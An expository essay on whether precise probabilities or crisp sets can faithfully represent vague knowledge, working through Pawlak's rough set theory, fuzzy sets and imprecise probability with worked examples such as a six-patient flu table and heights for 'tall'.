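# Rough Sets, Imprecise Probability and Vague Knowledge: Can Precise Probabilities Represent What Is Only Vaguely Known?

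## Vague knowledge and what it means to represent it faithfully

Vague knowledge is knowledge with borderline cases. A neighbour can know that John is tall, or that John's employer is doing well, without being able to say at what height or profit the description would stop being true. Economists, doctors, insurers and others who have to calculate with such knowledge usually turn it into a number first, often a probability.

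Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, argue that nobody can faithfully turn a vague signal about a company's future into a money value or a probability distribution. They studied the reports that financial analysts write about companies. In one example, an analyst wrote in 2011 that the profile of tofacitinib, a Pfizer drug, set it up to be a blockbuster. They argue that if the analyst had instead given the drug a 73% chance of becoming one, the number would have been arbitrary and would have misled clients. They support their claim with a short proof that no ordinary set can stand in for a *rough set*, a concept for which we know only what certainly falls under it and what possibly does.

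The claim joins two lines of thought, one about concepts without sharp boundaries and one about probabilities without numbers. In the second volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1903), Gottlob Frege required any concept fit for logic to have a sharp boundary, though Puryear, in *Frege on Vagueness and Ordinary Language*, doubts he meant that vague everyday words refer to nothing. John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that probabilities have numbers only in special cases and that some pairs cannot be ranked by size; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief quotes the passages. Russell (1923), in *Vagueness*, maintained that all language is vague and that a "penumbra" of doubtful cases surrounds the area where a word clearly applies. In 1965 Lotfi Zadeh introduced fuzzy sets, to which a thing can belong to a degree, such as 0.6. In 1982 Zdzisław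 Pawlak introduced rough sets, which have a boundary region of doubtful members instead of degrees. Peter Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) set out at length a theory in which a set of probability functions, rather than a single one, can represent a person's beliefs.

### States, events and probabilities

Suppose John's height, in whole centimetres, is somewhere from 140 to 210. The *state space* is the set of all ways the world might be, as far as the problem is concerned. Here it consists of the 71 possible heights. An *event* is a set of states. "John is over 180 cm" is the set of heights from 181 to 210, and the event occurs if his true height is one of them. This is also a *crisp set*, an ordinary set that every height is either in or out of. "And" corresponds exactly to the overlap of two sets, "or" to the two sets combined, and "not" to everything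 outside a set.

A *partition* divides the state space into classes that do not overlap and together cover it. If John stands against a door frame with pencil marks at 170 and 180, an onlooker learns whether his height is below 170, from 170 to 180, or above 180. Economists ordinarily model information this way. A finer partition is more informative, as *On the Structure of Information* (2024) explains, so the onlooker would learn more if another mark at 175 split the middle class. Xiao (2025), in a follow-up also titled *Vague Knowledge*, points out that the standard treatment counts a signal that does not partition the state space as no information.

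A *probability function* gives every event a number from 0 to 1, gives the whole state space 1, and adds up over events that do not overlap. The onlooker might start with 0.3 for "below 170", 0.5 for the middle class and 0.2 for "above 180". When such numbers express how strongly someone believes something, philosophers call them *credences*. On learning an event E, a Bayesian moves from the old credence in X to a new one by Bayes' rule:

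p(X | E) = p(X and E) / p(E)

The evidence E, that John's head is at or above the lower mark, has prior probability 0.7. If the onlooker sees E, the credence in the middle class rises to 0.5/0.7, about 0.71, and the credence in "above 180" rises to 0.2/0.7, about 0.29.

Xiao and Zang write that calculating the conditional probability requires a definite answer, for each state, on whether it belongs to E, and they object that vague knowledge does not provide one. Suppose the onlooker hears only that John is tall. Applying the rule to "tall" requires the set of heights at which a man is tall, and nobody can say whether 175 is in it. A Bayesian can reply that the evidence is the remark itself, which a speaker either made or did not make. In models that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, hearing "tall" eliminates no height and moves credence towards the greater ones. But this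 reply requires some estimate of how readily people call a man of each height "tall". Much of the dispute is over whether anyone's knowledge supports such estimates.

### Four ways of not knowing exactly

People say "vague" of several quite different conditions, and the case against numbers is not equally strong in all of them.

The word "tall" is vague. Xiao and Zang suppose a common understanding on which men above 180 cm are tall and men below 170 cm are not, which leaves a man of 175 cm in between. Measuring him again would not settle whether he is tall, because everyone already knows his height. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, gives the example of a glass that is two-thirds full. Asked whether it is "pretty full", even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to say yes or no. People also decline to say whether there is intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy,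 but they decline because they do not know.

That second kind of reluctance comes from ignorance of a sharp fact. Whether a patient has flu, in the sense of an infection with the virus, has a definite answer that a laboratory can find. Pawlak (2005), in *Orthodox and Non-Orthodox Sets*, treats vagueness as a property of sets and uncertainty as a property of their elements. "Infected" is a sharp set, and the doubt is about whether one patient belongs to it, whereas with "tall" the doubt would remain even if the doctor knew everything about the man.

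Epistemicists, among them the philosopher Timothy Williamson, reject this separation. They hold that "John is tall" is either true or false even at 175 cm, although nobody may be able to find out which. Watson, in *Vagueness*, defends the view against the charge that it goes against common intuitions. If epistemicists are right, vagueness is a kind of ignorance, and a probability that John is tall makes as much sense in principle as a probability that he has flu. There is still a practical difference, because a swab can test for flu and no comparable test exists for "tall". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its entry on vagueness, distinguishes questions that are open only relative to some means of inquiry from absolute borderline cases, which no inquiry settles.

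An unspecific statement need not be vague. "John is between 170 and 190 cm" covers a wide range but has exact limits: it is true if he is 189 cm tall and false if he is 191 cm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. Evidence that the bias towards heads is about 2/3 is vague but specific, while evidence that it is definitely between 2/3 and 1 is determinate but unspecific.

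Vagueness is easily confused with generality, and Russell may have confused them even though he distinguished the two. He defined a vague representation as one that fits many different things, such as a smudged photograph that might equally be of Brown, Jones or Robinson. By that definition, an exact interval also seems vague. Williamson raised this objection, and *Russell’s Leibnizian Concept of Vagueness* defends Russell against it.

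Xiao and Zang have the same problem with one of their own cases. An analyst praised Google for having "consistently reinvested in innovation", and they model the effect on earnings as some amount greater than zero, with every positive amount still possible. The analyst's words are vague, whereas "greater than zero" is a very large but crisp event that a probability function can easily represent.

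*Ambiguity*, finally, is the decision theorist's word for a situation in which the outcomes are well defined but their probabilities are unknown, as with a draw from an urn whose mixture of colours is undisclosed (Daniel Ellsberg's urn is the famous one). Linguists use the word differently, for expressions with two meanings, such as "bat". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rise in global mean temperature of more than four degrees by 2080. The event is precisely defined, but people have no basis for choosing one credence over its neighbours, such as 0.75 over 0.7497.

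Xiao and Zang set ambiguity aside because, they say, an interval of numbers can represent it, while vague information has no numerical representation. But one of their examples of vague knowledge is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when nobody could forecast its scale and duration. Since deaths and months can be counted, this looks mostly like a case of unknown odds, and a proof about vague concepts would not apply to it. The Pfizer example involves both vagueness and unknown odds. "Blockbuster" is a vague term, but whatever sales threshold defined it, the analyst would still have been unsure whether the drug would pass it.

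### Three tests of faithfulness

Xiao and Zang call a representation faithful if it includes every state that is possibly true and excludes every state that is possibly false. Their proof relies on the borderline state, which is both possibly true and possibly false and so would have to be both included and excluded. In the follow-up, Xiao instead requires the set a person expresses to include every state she cannot tell apart from its core and exclude every state she can.

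Both definitions are about including and excluding states. A probability function spreads weight over the states, and includes or excludes them only at the extremes of 0 and 1. So a proof that no crisp set is faithful does not settle whether a probability distribution can be. Settling that requires a notion of faithfulness that applies to sets, single numbers and whole functions.

Russell's account of accuracy offers a starting point. For him, one system accurately represents another when the terms and the relations of the two match one to one, so that whenever some things stand in a relation, their counterparts stand in the corresponding relation. On a good map, the town to the west is the dot to the left. Carried over to states of knowledge, the idea gives three tests:

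- *Nothing lost*: different states of knowledge get different representations.
- *Nothing added*: the representation contains no distinction that the knowledge does not support.
- *Operations kept*: "and", "or" and "not" still come out right, so that combining or negating representations gives the same result as representing the combined or negated knowledge.

A representation may pass one test of faithfulness and fail another. Suppose a clerk replaces "tall" with "over 175 cm". The logical operations still work, since "not tall" becomes "175 cm or less" and nobody is both. But the cut adds a distinction between 175 and 176 that no ordinary speaker recognises. It also loses information, because a speaker whose borderline cases run from 170 to 180 and one whose borderline cases run from 174 to 176 end up with the same cut. Giving each speaker two cuts, 170 and 180 for the first and 174 and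 176 for the second, would preserve the difference and put the doubtful heights in a separate category. It would also add two sharp lines where there had been none. Russell warned that the penumbra, the range of borderline cases, has no exact limits either, and *A Treatise on Rough Sets* (Pawlak, 2005) mentions extensions of the theory in which the boundary region is not crisp.

Zadeh's degrees have other problems. If the degree of tallness rises in a straight line from 0 at 170 cm to 1 at 180 cm, a man of 173 cm is tall to degree 0.3. This improves on the single cut by preserving the width of the borderline zone. But nothing in the neighbour's knowledge supports 0.3 over 0.31, and Pawlak remarks that the origin of such degrees has long been discussed. The operations are easy to compute. "Not" subtracts the degree from 1, "and" takes the smaller of two degrees, and "or" takes the larger.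 At 175 cm, "tall and not tall" is therefore true to degree 0.5. Some people may accept that for a borderline man, but it departs from ordinary logic, in which the statement is false.

A probability function assigns zero to "tall and not tall", as ordinary logic requires. The difficulty is with "and" between different concepts. If the credence that John is tall is 0.5 and the credence that he is heavy is 0.5, the credence that he is both can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Pawlak notes the same limit for his own measure, the proportion of a class of indistinguishable objects that falls under a concept. Two separate credences therefore fail to preserve the operations. The complete function preserves them because it assigns a number to every event, including this one, but somebody's knowledge then has to support a great many exact numbers.

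Sets of probability functions ease that burden, and the risk lies more in how people summarise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that a range of values for each event leaves out part of the belief. If two coins from the same faulty mould have the same unknown chance of landing heads, somewhere from 0.2 to 0.8, then an interval from 0.2 to 0.8 is correct for each coin. But someone who saw only the two intervals could not tell this case from one with two unrelated coins. The set itself preserves the connection, because every function in it gives the two coins equal chances.

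## How rough sets approximate a concept from below and above

Rough set theory starts from records of the same few facts about a number of objects, some of which are alike in all those facts. In *Vagueness – a Rough Set View*, Pawlak illustrates the method with a table of six patients. It lists three symptoms for each and, in the last column, whether the patient has flu, which a laboratory might have determined.

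| Patient | Temperature | Headache | Muscle pain | Flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | high | no | yes | yes |
| p2 | high | yes | no | yes |
| p3 | very high | yes | yes | yes |
| p4 | normal | no | yes | no |
| p5 | high | yes | no | no |
| p6 | very high | no | yes | yes |

Patients p2 and p5 both have a headache, no muscle pain and a high temperature. No other two patients match on all three symptoms. The *indistinguishability relation* holds between patients whose symptoms are all the same, and it divides the six patients into five classes: {p2, p5} and four classes of one patient each. Pawlak, in *Sets, Fuzzy Sets and Rough Sets*, likens such classes to atoms. Someone who knows only the symptoms can include or exclude a whole class, but cannot split it.

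Suppose a doctor wants to describe the four flu patients, p1, p2, p3 and p6, by their symptoms. Patient p5 has the same symptoms as p2 but does not have flu, so any description must include both or neither. Pawlak therefore gives two descriptions. The *lower approximation* contains the patients whose symptoms make flu certain, judging by this table, which are p1, p3 and p6. The *upper approximation* contains every patient whose symptoms do not rule flu out, which adds p2 and p5 and leaves out only p4. Patients p2 and p5 make up the *boundary region*. The *accuracy* is the size of the lower approximation divided by the size of the upper one, here 3/5.

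For "does not have flu", the lower approximation contains only p4, and the upper approximation contains p2, p4 and p5. The boundary is still p2 and p5, but the accuracy is only 1/3 because only one of the three possible cases is certain.

In general, write U for the set of all objects, X for the set of objects that fall under the concept, and [x] for the class of objects indistinguishable from x. Then:

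lower(X) = { x in U : [x] ⊆ X }

upper(X) = { x in U : [x] ∩ X ≠ ∅ }

boundary(X) = upper(X) − lower(X)

accuracy(X) = |lower(X)| / |upper(X)|

An object is in the lower approximation of a concept if everything that looks like it falls under the concept, and in the upper approximation if at least one thing that looks like it does. If the boundary is empty, the set is *definable*, meaning that it is a union of whole classes, and its accuracy is 1. Otherwise it is *rough*. The lower approximation is the largest definable set inside X, and the upper approximation is the smallest definable set containing X. Yao, Wong and Lin (1997), in *A Review of Rough Set Models*, point out that accuracy is 1 minus the distance between the two approximations. The distance between two sets is the number of elements on which they differ, divided by the number that are in at least one of them. The two approximations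 of "flu" differ on two patients out of five, so the distance is 2/5 and the accuracy is 3/5.

The approximations also yield rules. In *Distinguishing Vagueness from Ambiguity in Rough Set Approximations*, Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński separate certain rules, which come from the lower approximation, from possible rules, which come from the upper one. In the patient table, "if the temperature is very high, the patient has flu" is a certain rule, supported by p3 and p6. "If the patient has a headache and a high temperature, flu is possible" is a possible rule. "Certain" means only that no patient in the table is a counterexample, which is weak evidence with six patients.

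### More symptoms, fewer symptoms

How rough a concept is depends on which columns the doctor may use. Here is how rough "has flu" is when we remove some columns from the patient table.

| Symptoms used | Certainly flu | Possibly flu | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | p1, p3, p6 | all but p4 | 3/5 |
| Temperature | p3, p6 | all but p4 | 2/5 |
| Headache and muscle pain | p3 | all six | 1/6 |
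| Headache | nobody | all six | 0 |

Adding a column can only split classes. If a patient's old class contained only flu patients, or no flu patients, the same is true of the patient's new class. So no patient whose classification was certain becomes doubtful, and the boundary never widens. Banerjee, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) leave the proof as an exercise in *Foundations of Rough Set Theory*.

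A finer table need not narrow the boundary either. With temperature and muscle pain alone, the only doubtful patients are p2 and p5. Asking about headaches as well separates p3 from p6, but both have flu, so the answer does not help the doctor diagnose it. Greco and colleagues call a set of columns a *reduct* if it preserves the lower approximation but would no longer do so if any column were removed. The patient table has two reducts, temperature with headache and temperature with muscle pain, so the doctor needs temperature and only one of the other two. Much of the practical use of rough sets is in finding which questions are unnecessary.

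Replacing attributes can make a certain classification doubtful, whereas adding attributes cannot. If we classify patients by temperature alone, p6 certainly has flu. If we use headache and muscle pain instead, we cannot distinguish p6 from p4, who does not have flu, so it becomes doubtful whether p6 has it.

Pawlak sorts rough sets into four kinds, according to whether the lower approximation is empty and whether the upper one takes in everybody. He speaks of sets that are more or less "observable", while Banerjee and colleagues call them more or less definable:

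- *Roughly definable*: some objects are certainly in and some are certainly out. With all three symptoms, "has flu" is of this kind.
- *Externally undefinable*: some objects are certainly in, but none is certainly out. With headache and muscle pain, p3 certainly has flu, and the doctor can clear nobody.
- *Internally undefinable*: some objects are certainly out, but none is certainly in. "Does not have flu" is of this kind with the same two symptoms, since the doctor can rule out p3 and cannot confirm anyone else.
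- *Totally undefinable*: the doctor cannot place a single object either way. This is what happens to "has flu" when only the headache column is left.

A concept is externally undefinable exactly when its negation is internally undefinable, as the two middle examples illustrate.

### What the two approximations leave out

If the laboratory had swapped two samples, so that p5 has flu and p2 does not, the set of flu patients would be {p1, p3, p5, p6}, but both approximations would stay the same. Six patients form 64 possible sets. Half of these contain both p2 and p5 or neither, and are therefore definable. The other 32 contain exactly one of them, and they form 16 pairs whose members have the same approximations.

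The literature defines a rough set in several ways. In one of Pawlak's definitions, it is the family of all sets with the same two approximations. Others define it as the pair of approximations. These definitions are not quite equivalent, as Yao and colleagues show with three objects, a, b and c, of which b and c are indistinguishable. There are nine ways to pair a definable set with a definable set that contains it, but only six of those pairs are the approximations of any set. One of the other three pairs has an empty lower approximation and an upper approximation containing only a. No set can have those approximations, because a is the only member of its class and so must be in both approximations or in neither.

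In Pawlak's model, an object is a borderline case only if another object looks the same but has the opposite status. Patient p2, for example, is borderline only because of p5.

The upper approximation of "X and Y" also cannot be computed from the approximations of X and Y. Suppose that exactly one of the six patients smokes. If it is p2, then going by the symptoms, nobody certainly smokes, and p2 and p5 possibly do. The same is true if it is p5. But the upper approximation of "has flu and smokes" differs between the two cases. If p2 is the smoker, p2 has flu and smokes, so the upper approximation is {p2, p5}. If p5 is the smoker, nobody has flu and smokes, so it is empty.

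The failure is only partial, because the lower approximation still comes out right for "and": an object certainly falls under both concepts if it certainly falls under each. The upper approximation likewise comes out right for "or". "Not" also works, since an object is certainly not X exactly when it is outside the upper approximation of X. Pawlak, Polkowski and Skowron note in *Rough Sets* that definable sets obey all three operations, so the failures arise only with rough sets. Banerjee and colleagues state that the upper approximation of "and" goes wrong exactly when some class contains members of X and members of Y but nothing that is both.

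One can still define the "and" of two pairs by a formula, as the overlap of the lower approximations together with the overlap of the upper ones. Yao and colleagues describe algebras of this sort, which are mathematically well behaved. But when the rule is applied to "has flu" and "does not have flu", the lower approximations have no one in common, while the upper ones share p2 and p5, so each of them possibly has flu and does not have it at the same time. Zadeh's degrees depart from ordinary logic in the same way. As a stand-in for the set of flu patients, then, the pair of approximations fails *operations kept*. It also fails *nothing lost*, since it cannot show whether p2 or p5 is the one who is ill. As a summary of only what the symptoms reveal, it loses nothing in the swapped-samples case, because the symptoms never separated the two.

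### Coarse records and vague words

The last column of the patient table has a yes or no for everybody, so nothing in the table is vague in the way that "tall" is. The doctor is in doubt about p2 only because the three symptoms are all the information available.

If we apply the method to the exact heights of 71 men, one for each whole centimetre from 140 to 210, each man is the only member of his class. Every set of these men is then definable and has an empty boundary, so "tall" comes out as crisp, although the man of 175 cm is still a borderline case. Another problem arises before any approximation, because the formulas take the set X as given and nobody can supply the set of tall men.

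Pawlak offers an answer of sorts in the paper with the patient table, where he attributes vagueness to "the lack of information about some elements of the universe". Roughness is then always relative to some body of data, which is why in 2005 he called the definition of a rough set subjective, unlike that of a classical set. This account is consistent but fits his own examples badly. He gives odd numbers as a precise concept and beauty as a vague one, but it is hard to see what missing information about a painting would settle whether it is beautiful.

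Banerjee and colleagues report that Pawlak changed his views. In the 1980s he held that rough sets deal with vagueness proper, whereas fuzzy sets deal only with the degree to which an object belongs. Later he treated the two theories as complementary, one for gradual knowledge and the other for grainy knowledge. He borrowed an example from Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, in which fuzzy sets concern the shades of grey in a digital image and rough sets concern the size of its pixels. Dubois and Prade, in a passage that Greco and colleagues quote, went further and called indiscernibility and vagueness "distinct facets of imperfect knowledge". If they are right, a rough set as such is not a model of a vague concept, and it can model a perfectly sharp concept that someone observes only coarsely.

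Banerjee and colleagues do not want to give up the connection. They list four explanations of why a borderline case is borderline:

- it has a definite status that people do not know or cannot know;
- it is neither in nor out;
- it is partly in and partly out;
- its status varies with the context.

They put rough sets mainly under the second explanation, with traces of the third and fourth. This looks wrong for patient p2, who has flu, but the doctor cannot tell from the symptoms. That is the first explanation, which epistemicists give for all vagueness. The second explanation fits only if the concept is something like "recognisable as flu from these symptoms", in which case p2 and p5 do have the same status.

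They argue more generally that some kind of indistinguishability underlies every vague concept. If a man with a full head of hair loses one hair at a time, no single step seems to turn him from not bald to bald, because neighbouring stages are too alike. The argument is plausible, but being too alike in this sense differs from having identical entries in a table, because many unnoticeable steps add up to an obvious difference.

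A better answer to where X comes from is that people learn concepts from examples, an approach that Andrzej Skowron and others developed and that Pawlak's 2005 paper describes. The method starts with some men whom speakers have called tall and others whom they have called not tall, rather than a complete set of tall men. Suppose the records give height in steps of five centimetres, and speakers called one man in the 175–179 step tall and another not tall. That step is then in the boundary, partly because the records are coarse and partly because speakers do not apply the word uniformly. The method can be applied to "tall" after all, but the boundary mixes these two sources of doubt and does not show how much is due to each.

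### Starting from two sets instead of one

Greco, Matarazzo and Słowiński separate the two sources of doubt by replacing the single set X with two sets that do not overlap, one for the objects that surely fall under the concept and one for those that surely do not. Objects in neither set are doubtful before anyone looks at the records. They then take the lower approximation of each set, which keeps an object only if everything that looks like it is in the same set. They call the first kind of doubt vagueness and the second, which comes from coarse records, ambiguity. This use of "ambiguity" is unrelated to Ellsberg's urn.

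Their example is an engineering school with fifteen applicants, whose school grades in mathematics, physics, literature and philosophy are "good", "medium" or "bad". At first the admissions committee has to say yes or no to everyone, and it accepts six and rejects nine. Applicants with the same grades always get the same decision, so the boundary is empty and the committee's concept of a good applicant looks crisp. Then the committee may also answer "doubtful". Now it surely accepts two, surely rejects seven and is in doubt about six. S6 and S9 have the same grades in all four subjects, but the committee is in doubt about S6 and rejects S9, so S9 can no longer count as a certain rejection on the basis of grades. This leaves seven applicants undecided, the six doubtful ones and S9.

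The forced yes-or-no answers had hidden all of this, and the first table would have passed for a record of a sharp concept.

The same construction gives a sensible account of "tall". Xiao and Zang suppose a common understanding of the word on which heights from 170 to 180 cm are borderline. An onlooker who has only a door frame with pencil marks at 165 and 185 cm can be sure that a man above the upper mark is tall and that a man below the lower mark is not. Between the marks he is in doubt, but his doubt about a man of 183 cm comes from the marks, while his doubt about a man of 175 cm comes from the word. Replacing the marks with a tape measure would remove only the first doubt. This is the right result, and the original method, with its single set X, could not produce it.

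Greco and colleagues also have a version that treats "good" as better than "medium", not just different from it. Here an applicant is certainly good only if everyone with grades at least as high in every subject also counts as good. This is a natural requirement for a word like "tall", because nobody can be certainly tall if someone taller is a doubtful case.

### The boundary has exact edges

In all of these constructions, the lower approximation, the upper approximation and the boundary region are crisp sets, which is a problem for anyone who wants to model vague words. A model of "tall" might count a man of 181 cm as certainly tall and a man of 180 cm as a borderline case, but speakers who cannot say where "tall" begins cannot say where "certainly tall" begins either. Philosophers use the term *higher-order vagueness* for this lack of a sharp line between the borderline cases and the clear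 cases or clear non-cases.

Pawlak's boundary region has had a sharp line on each side from the beginning, although he presented it as an implementation of Frege's idea of a concept without a sharp boundary. In the translation Pawlak quotes, Frege wrote of "an area that had not a sharp boundary-line all around". Pawlak, Polkowski and Skowron are more candid, writing that a vague concept is "replaced by a pair of precise concepts". Such a pair may be useful without representing the vague concept faithfully.

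The objection applies even to the patient table, where the doubtful patients are exactly p2 and p5 and there is nothing vague about two patients having the same entries. The entries are words such as "high" and "normal", and somebody had to decide where one ends and the other begins. If p4's temperature was slightly raised and the nurse had written "high" instead of "normal", p4, who does not have flu, would have the same entries as p1, who does. Patient p1 would then drop out of the lower approximation, nobody would be certainly free of flu, and the accuracy would fall from 3/5 to 1/3. The edges are exact because the nurse settled the vague cases before the method began. Recording the temperature to a tenth of a degree would avoid the vague word, but nearly every patient would then be in a class of one, and the boundary would be empty for a reason unrelated to flu.

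Skowron and Swiniarski (2005), two developers of the theory, accept the objection that Pawlak's approximations are crisp and so do not meet the condition of higher-order vagueness. They reply by letting the approximations change, because a learner never has all the data, new cases keep arriving, and the concept being learned may itself shift. Pawlak endorsed this reply in the same year.

Suppose a seventh patient is added to the patient table, with no headache, muscle pain and a high temperature, and without flu. These are p1's symptoms, so p1 moves from the certain cases to the doubtful ones, and the accuracy drops to 1/3. Adding a patient without recording new symptoms can make existing cases doubtful but never resolve doubts about them, whereas adding a symptom can only resolve doubts. The three symptoms allow twelve combinations, of which the table contains five. A learner has to generalise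 to the other seven, and two reasonable ways of generalising may classify the same new patient differently.

This is a convincing account of learning, and it explains why nobody should treat today's boundary as final. It is a weaker reply to the objection, because the learner has exact approximations with seven patients and again with eight. The claim about "tall" was that competent speakers have no exact boundary at any time, even if they will never meet another example.

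*Higher order vagueness and rough sets* (2013) accepts that the boundary region in Pawlak's theory has to be precise, but proposes additional principles by which a revised theory could accommodate higher-order vagueness on philosophical grounds, without relying on a learner. *Vagueness and Roughness* may help with part of the problem by treating a vague set as the family of all the sharp sets between a lower and an upper limit. Each of these sets is the meaning of a sharp term that could replace the vague one. "Tall" would then correspond to "over 171 cm", "over 172 cm" and so on, with none of these cuts privileged. This removes the arbitrary choice of a single cut, but the lower and upper limits are still exact.

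A defender of changing approximations could consider all the boundaries that further data might produce, but this would still give sharp lines. Some patients would be doubtful under every continuation of the data and others only under some, which looks like the gradual fading that the objection demands. But the patients who are doubtful under every continuation again form an exact set, and so do those who are doubtful under at least one. Repeating the step only adds more sharp lines.

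## Whether a crisp set can represent a rough set

In Proposition 2, Xiao and Zang prove that no crisp set can faithfully represent a rough set, but another rough set can. The proof is short and, given their definition of "faithful", valid. Since they treat a number as a crisp set, they conclude that numbers cannot faithfully represent vague knowledge. This conclusion does not follow from the proposition, mostly because a rough set itself consists of two crisp sets, which give its boundary region exact edges.

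Their example is "tall", with limits at 170 and 180 cm. The state space has 71 heights. The lower approximation contains the 30 from 181 up and the upper approximation the 41 from 170 up, which leaves 11 in the boundary. The height 180 cm is a crisp set with one member, since a man either has that height or does not.

### The proof, step by step

Let V be the rough set and C a crisp set proposed to represent it. A state is possibly true if it is in upper(V), and possibly false if it is outside lower(V). To represent V faithfully, C must include every possibly true state and exclude every possibly false one. Suppose it does.

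1. C includes every possibly true state, so upper(V) ⊆ C.
2. C excludes every possibly false state, so it has no members outside lower(V), and C ⊆ lower(V).
3. Steps 1 and 2 together give upper(V) ⊆ lower(V).
4. A lower approximation always lies inside the upper one, so the two must be equal.
5. But V is rough, so its two approximations differ. No faithful C exists.

In the example, C would have to both include and exclude each of the 11 boundary heights, so any choice of C breaks one demand per height. "Over 171 cm" wrongly excludes two heights and wrongly includes nine, while "over 179 cm" wrongly excludes ten and wrongly includes one. Both cuts make 11 errors, so they are equally bad by this definition.

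The number 180 does much worse, with 41 broken demands, but 30 of these concern men over 180 cm, who are certainly tall. The number fails on those 30 because it is too specific, not because "tall" is vague. It would be fairer to compare "tall" with a cut such as "over 175 cm".

The positive half applies the same demands to a rough set φ. Its upper approximation has to include every possibly true state, and its lower approximation has to exclude every possibly false one:

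upper(V) ⊆ upper(φ) and lower(φ) ⊆ lower(V)

V meets these conditions, so a faithful φ exists. But the rough set with an empty lower approximation and everything in its upper one meets them too. Someone who heard that John is tall could report only that any height might or might not count, and the conditions would class this report as faithful. The same report would be just as faithful to "short". The conditions stop φ from being more definite than V but don't limit how vague it can be, so they guarantee *nothing added* but not *nothing lost*.

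We can easily repair the definition by requiring the approximations of φ to equal those of V. This excludes the empty report, and the negative half still holds. But the definition then comes close to requiring a copy, and a crisp set, which has no boundary, unsurprisingly cannot copy a set that has one. Many representations are codes, such as a bar code, which represents a product without resembling it. Nothing so far rules out a crisp set that represents "tall" in that way. The three tests of faithfulness are better suited to this possibility because they leave open what the representation looks like.

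### More descriptions than definable sets

In the example of the six patients, the doctor knows only their three symptoms, which sort them into five classes. Four of the classes contain a single patient, who either certainly has a given disease or certainly does not. For the class {p2, p5}, the doctor may also be in doubt. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 possible rough descriptions of a disease. A definable set can only include or exclude each of the five classes, so there are 2⁵ = 32 definable sets. Because there are more descriptions than definable sets, any code that assigns a definable set to each description must give at least two different descriptions the same set, and so it fails *nothing lost*.

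*Nelson algebras, residuated lattices and rough sets* (Järvinen, Radeleczki and Rivieccio, 2024) credits M. Gehrke and E. Walker with the general formula for the number of rough sets. The number is a product, with a factor of two for every class with one object and a factor of three for every larger class. For definable sets, the factor is two for every class. The shortfall therefore grows with coarseness. If the doctor asks only about headaches, the patients fall into two classes of three, which give nine rough sets and four definable sets.

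For a word like "tall", there are 72 places to put a single cut among the 71 heights, including the two extremes at which everybody or nobody is tall. There are 2,628 ways to place a lower and an upper limit, if the two may coincide. Replacing each speaker's two limits with a single cut therefore gives the same cut to many speakers whose limits differ.

The counting argument only works for finite tables, though. With infinitely many classes of two or more objects, the rough descriptions and the definable sets can be paired one to one. The argument therefore might not apply to a state space of company earnings with no upper limit.

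### A code that needs a key

The doctor could also use sets that are not definable. Six patients form 64 ordinary subsets, enough for the 48 descriptions, and Järvinen and colleagues describe a way of choosing them. In their method, one patient represents each class with more than one member, so p2 could represent {p2, p5}. The code for a description consists of all the patients who are certainly ill, plus the representative of each doubtful class. "Has flu" becomes {p1, p2, p3, p6}. No code contains p5 without p2, which excludes 16 of the 64 subsets and leaves exactly 48.

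Anyone who knows the rule can recover both approximations from the code. Someone who does not know it will take {p1, p2, p3, p6} for a list of flu patients and believe that p2 has flu and p5 does not, which the symptoms do not support. That belief happens to be true in this table, but if the two samples were swapped, the code would be the same and the belief would be false. If p5 were the representative, the reader would believe the reverse, with no more support. Any subset of the patients, read as a list, either includes or excludes each of p2 and p5, and the symptoms give no basis for including one and excluding the other.

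For a reader who has the key, the coded set adds nothing to the rough set. But then the presence of p2 in the coded set no longer means by itself that p2 has flu. If p5 is absent, it means that the doctor is in doubt about both. Whether the coded set represents the doctor's knowledge depends on whether we count the key as part of the representation. If we do, the set alone doesn't represent that knowledge.

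### "Or" and "not" cannot both survive

The test with the most force against single sets is *operations kept*. Write a rough set as a pair (A, B), with A for the lower approximation and B for the upper one. The algebra of such pairs, which T. B. Iwiński began to study in the 1980s, has three rules:

(A, B) or (D, E) = (A ∪ D, B ∪ E)

(A, B) and (D, E) = (A ∩ D, B ∩ E)

not (A, B) = (not B, not A)

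The rule for "not" takes the complements of the two sets and swaps them. When we join "has flu" and "does not have flu" with "or", the result is possible for all six patients but certain only for p1, p3, p4 and p6. In general, a rough set joined with its negation by "or" is certain everywhere except in the boundary.

Ordinary sets never behave like this, since a set and its complement together always contain everything. Now suppose that some code f gives each pair a single set, turning "or" into union and "not" into complement. Then:

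f(flu or not flu) = f(flu) ∪ (complement of f(flu)) = everything

If all six certainly have a property, its pair is (everybody, everybody). Joining this pair with its negation, (nobody, nobody), leaves it unchanged, so by the same calculation f also gives it the set of everything. The pair for "flu or not flu" is different, because it leaves p2 and p5 in doubt. Since f gives both pairs the same set, it fails *nothing lost*.

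This theorem serves Xiao and Zang's purposes better than Proposition 2. It holds whatever the coded sets contain, so they need not be sets of patients, and it covers infinite tables as well as finite ones. No choice of key avoids it. It does not rule out a code that keeps only some of the operations. The code with representatives keeps "or" and "and", as Järvinen and colleagues report, and fails only on "not". It codes "does not have flu" as {p2, p4}, but the complement of the code for "has flu" is {p4, p5}.

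Sometimes crisp sets cannot preserve even negation alone. If the doctor asks only about headaches, "has flu" is certain for nobody and possible for everybody, and the same is true of "does not have flu". The pair (nobody, everybody) is therefore its own negation, but no subset of a non-empty set equals its own complement.

A different "not" might seem to avoid the trouble. *Discrete dualities for some algebras from rough sets* (Düntsch and Orłowska, 2026) sets out two others alongside the one above. In one, "not flu" means "flu is ruled out", and in the other it means "flu is not certain". Both give crisp results. Here are the results of all three for the patient table.

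| Meaning of "not flu" | Certain for | Possible for | "Flu or not flu" in doubt for | "Flu and not flu" possible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two sets | p4 | p2, p4, p5 | p2, p5 | p2, p5 |
| Flu is ruled out | p4 | p4 | p2, p5 | nobody |
| Flu is not certain | p2, p4, p5 | p2, p4, p5 | nobody | p2, p5 |

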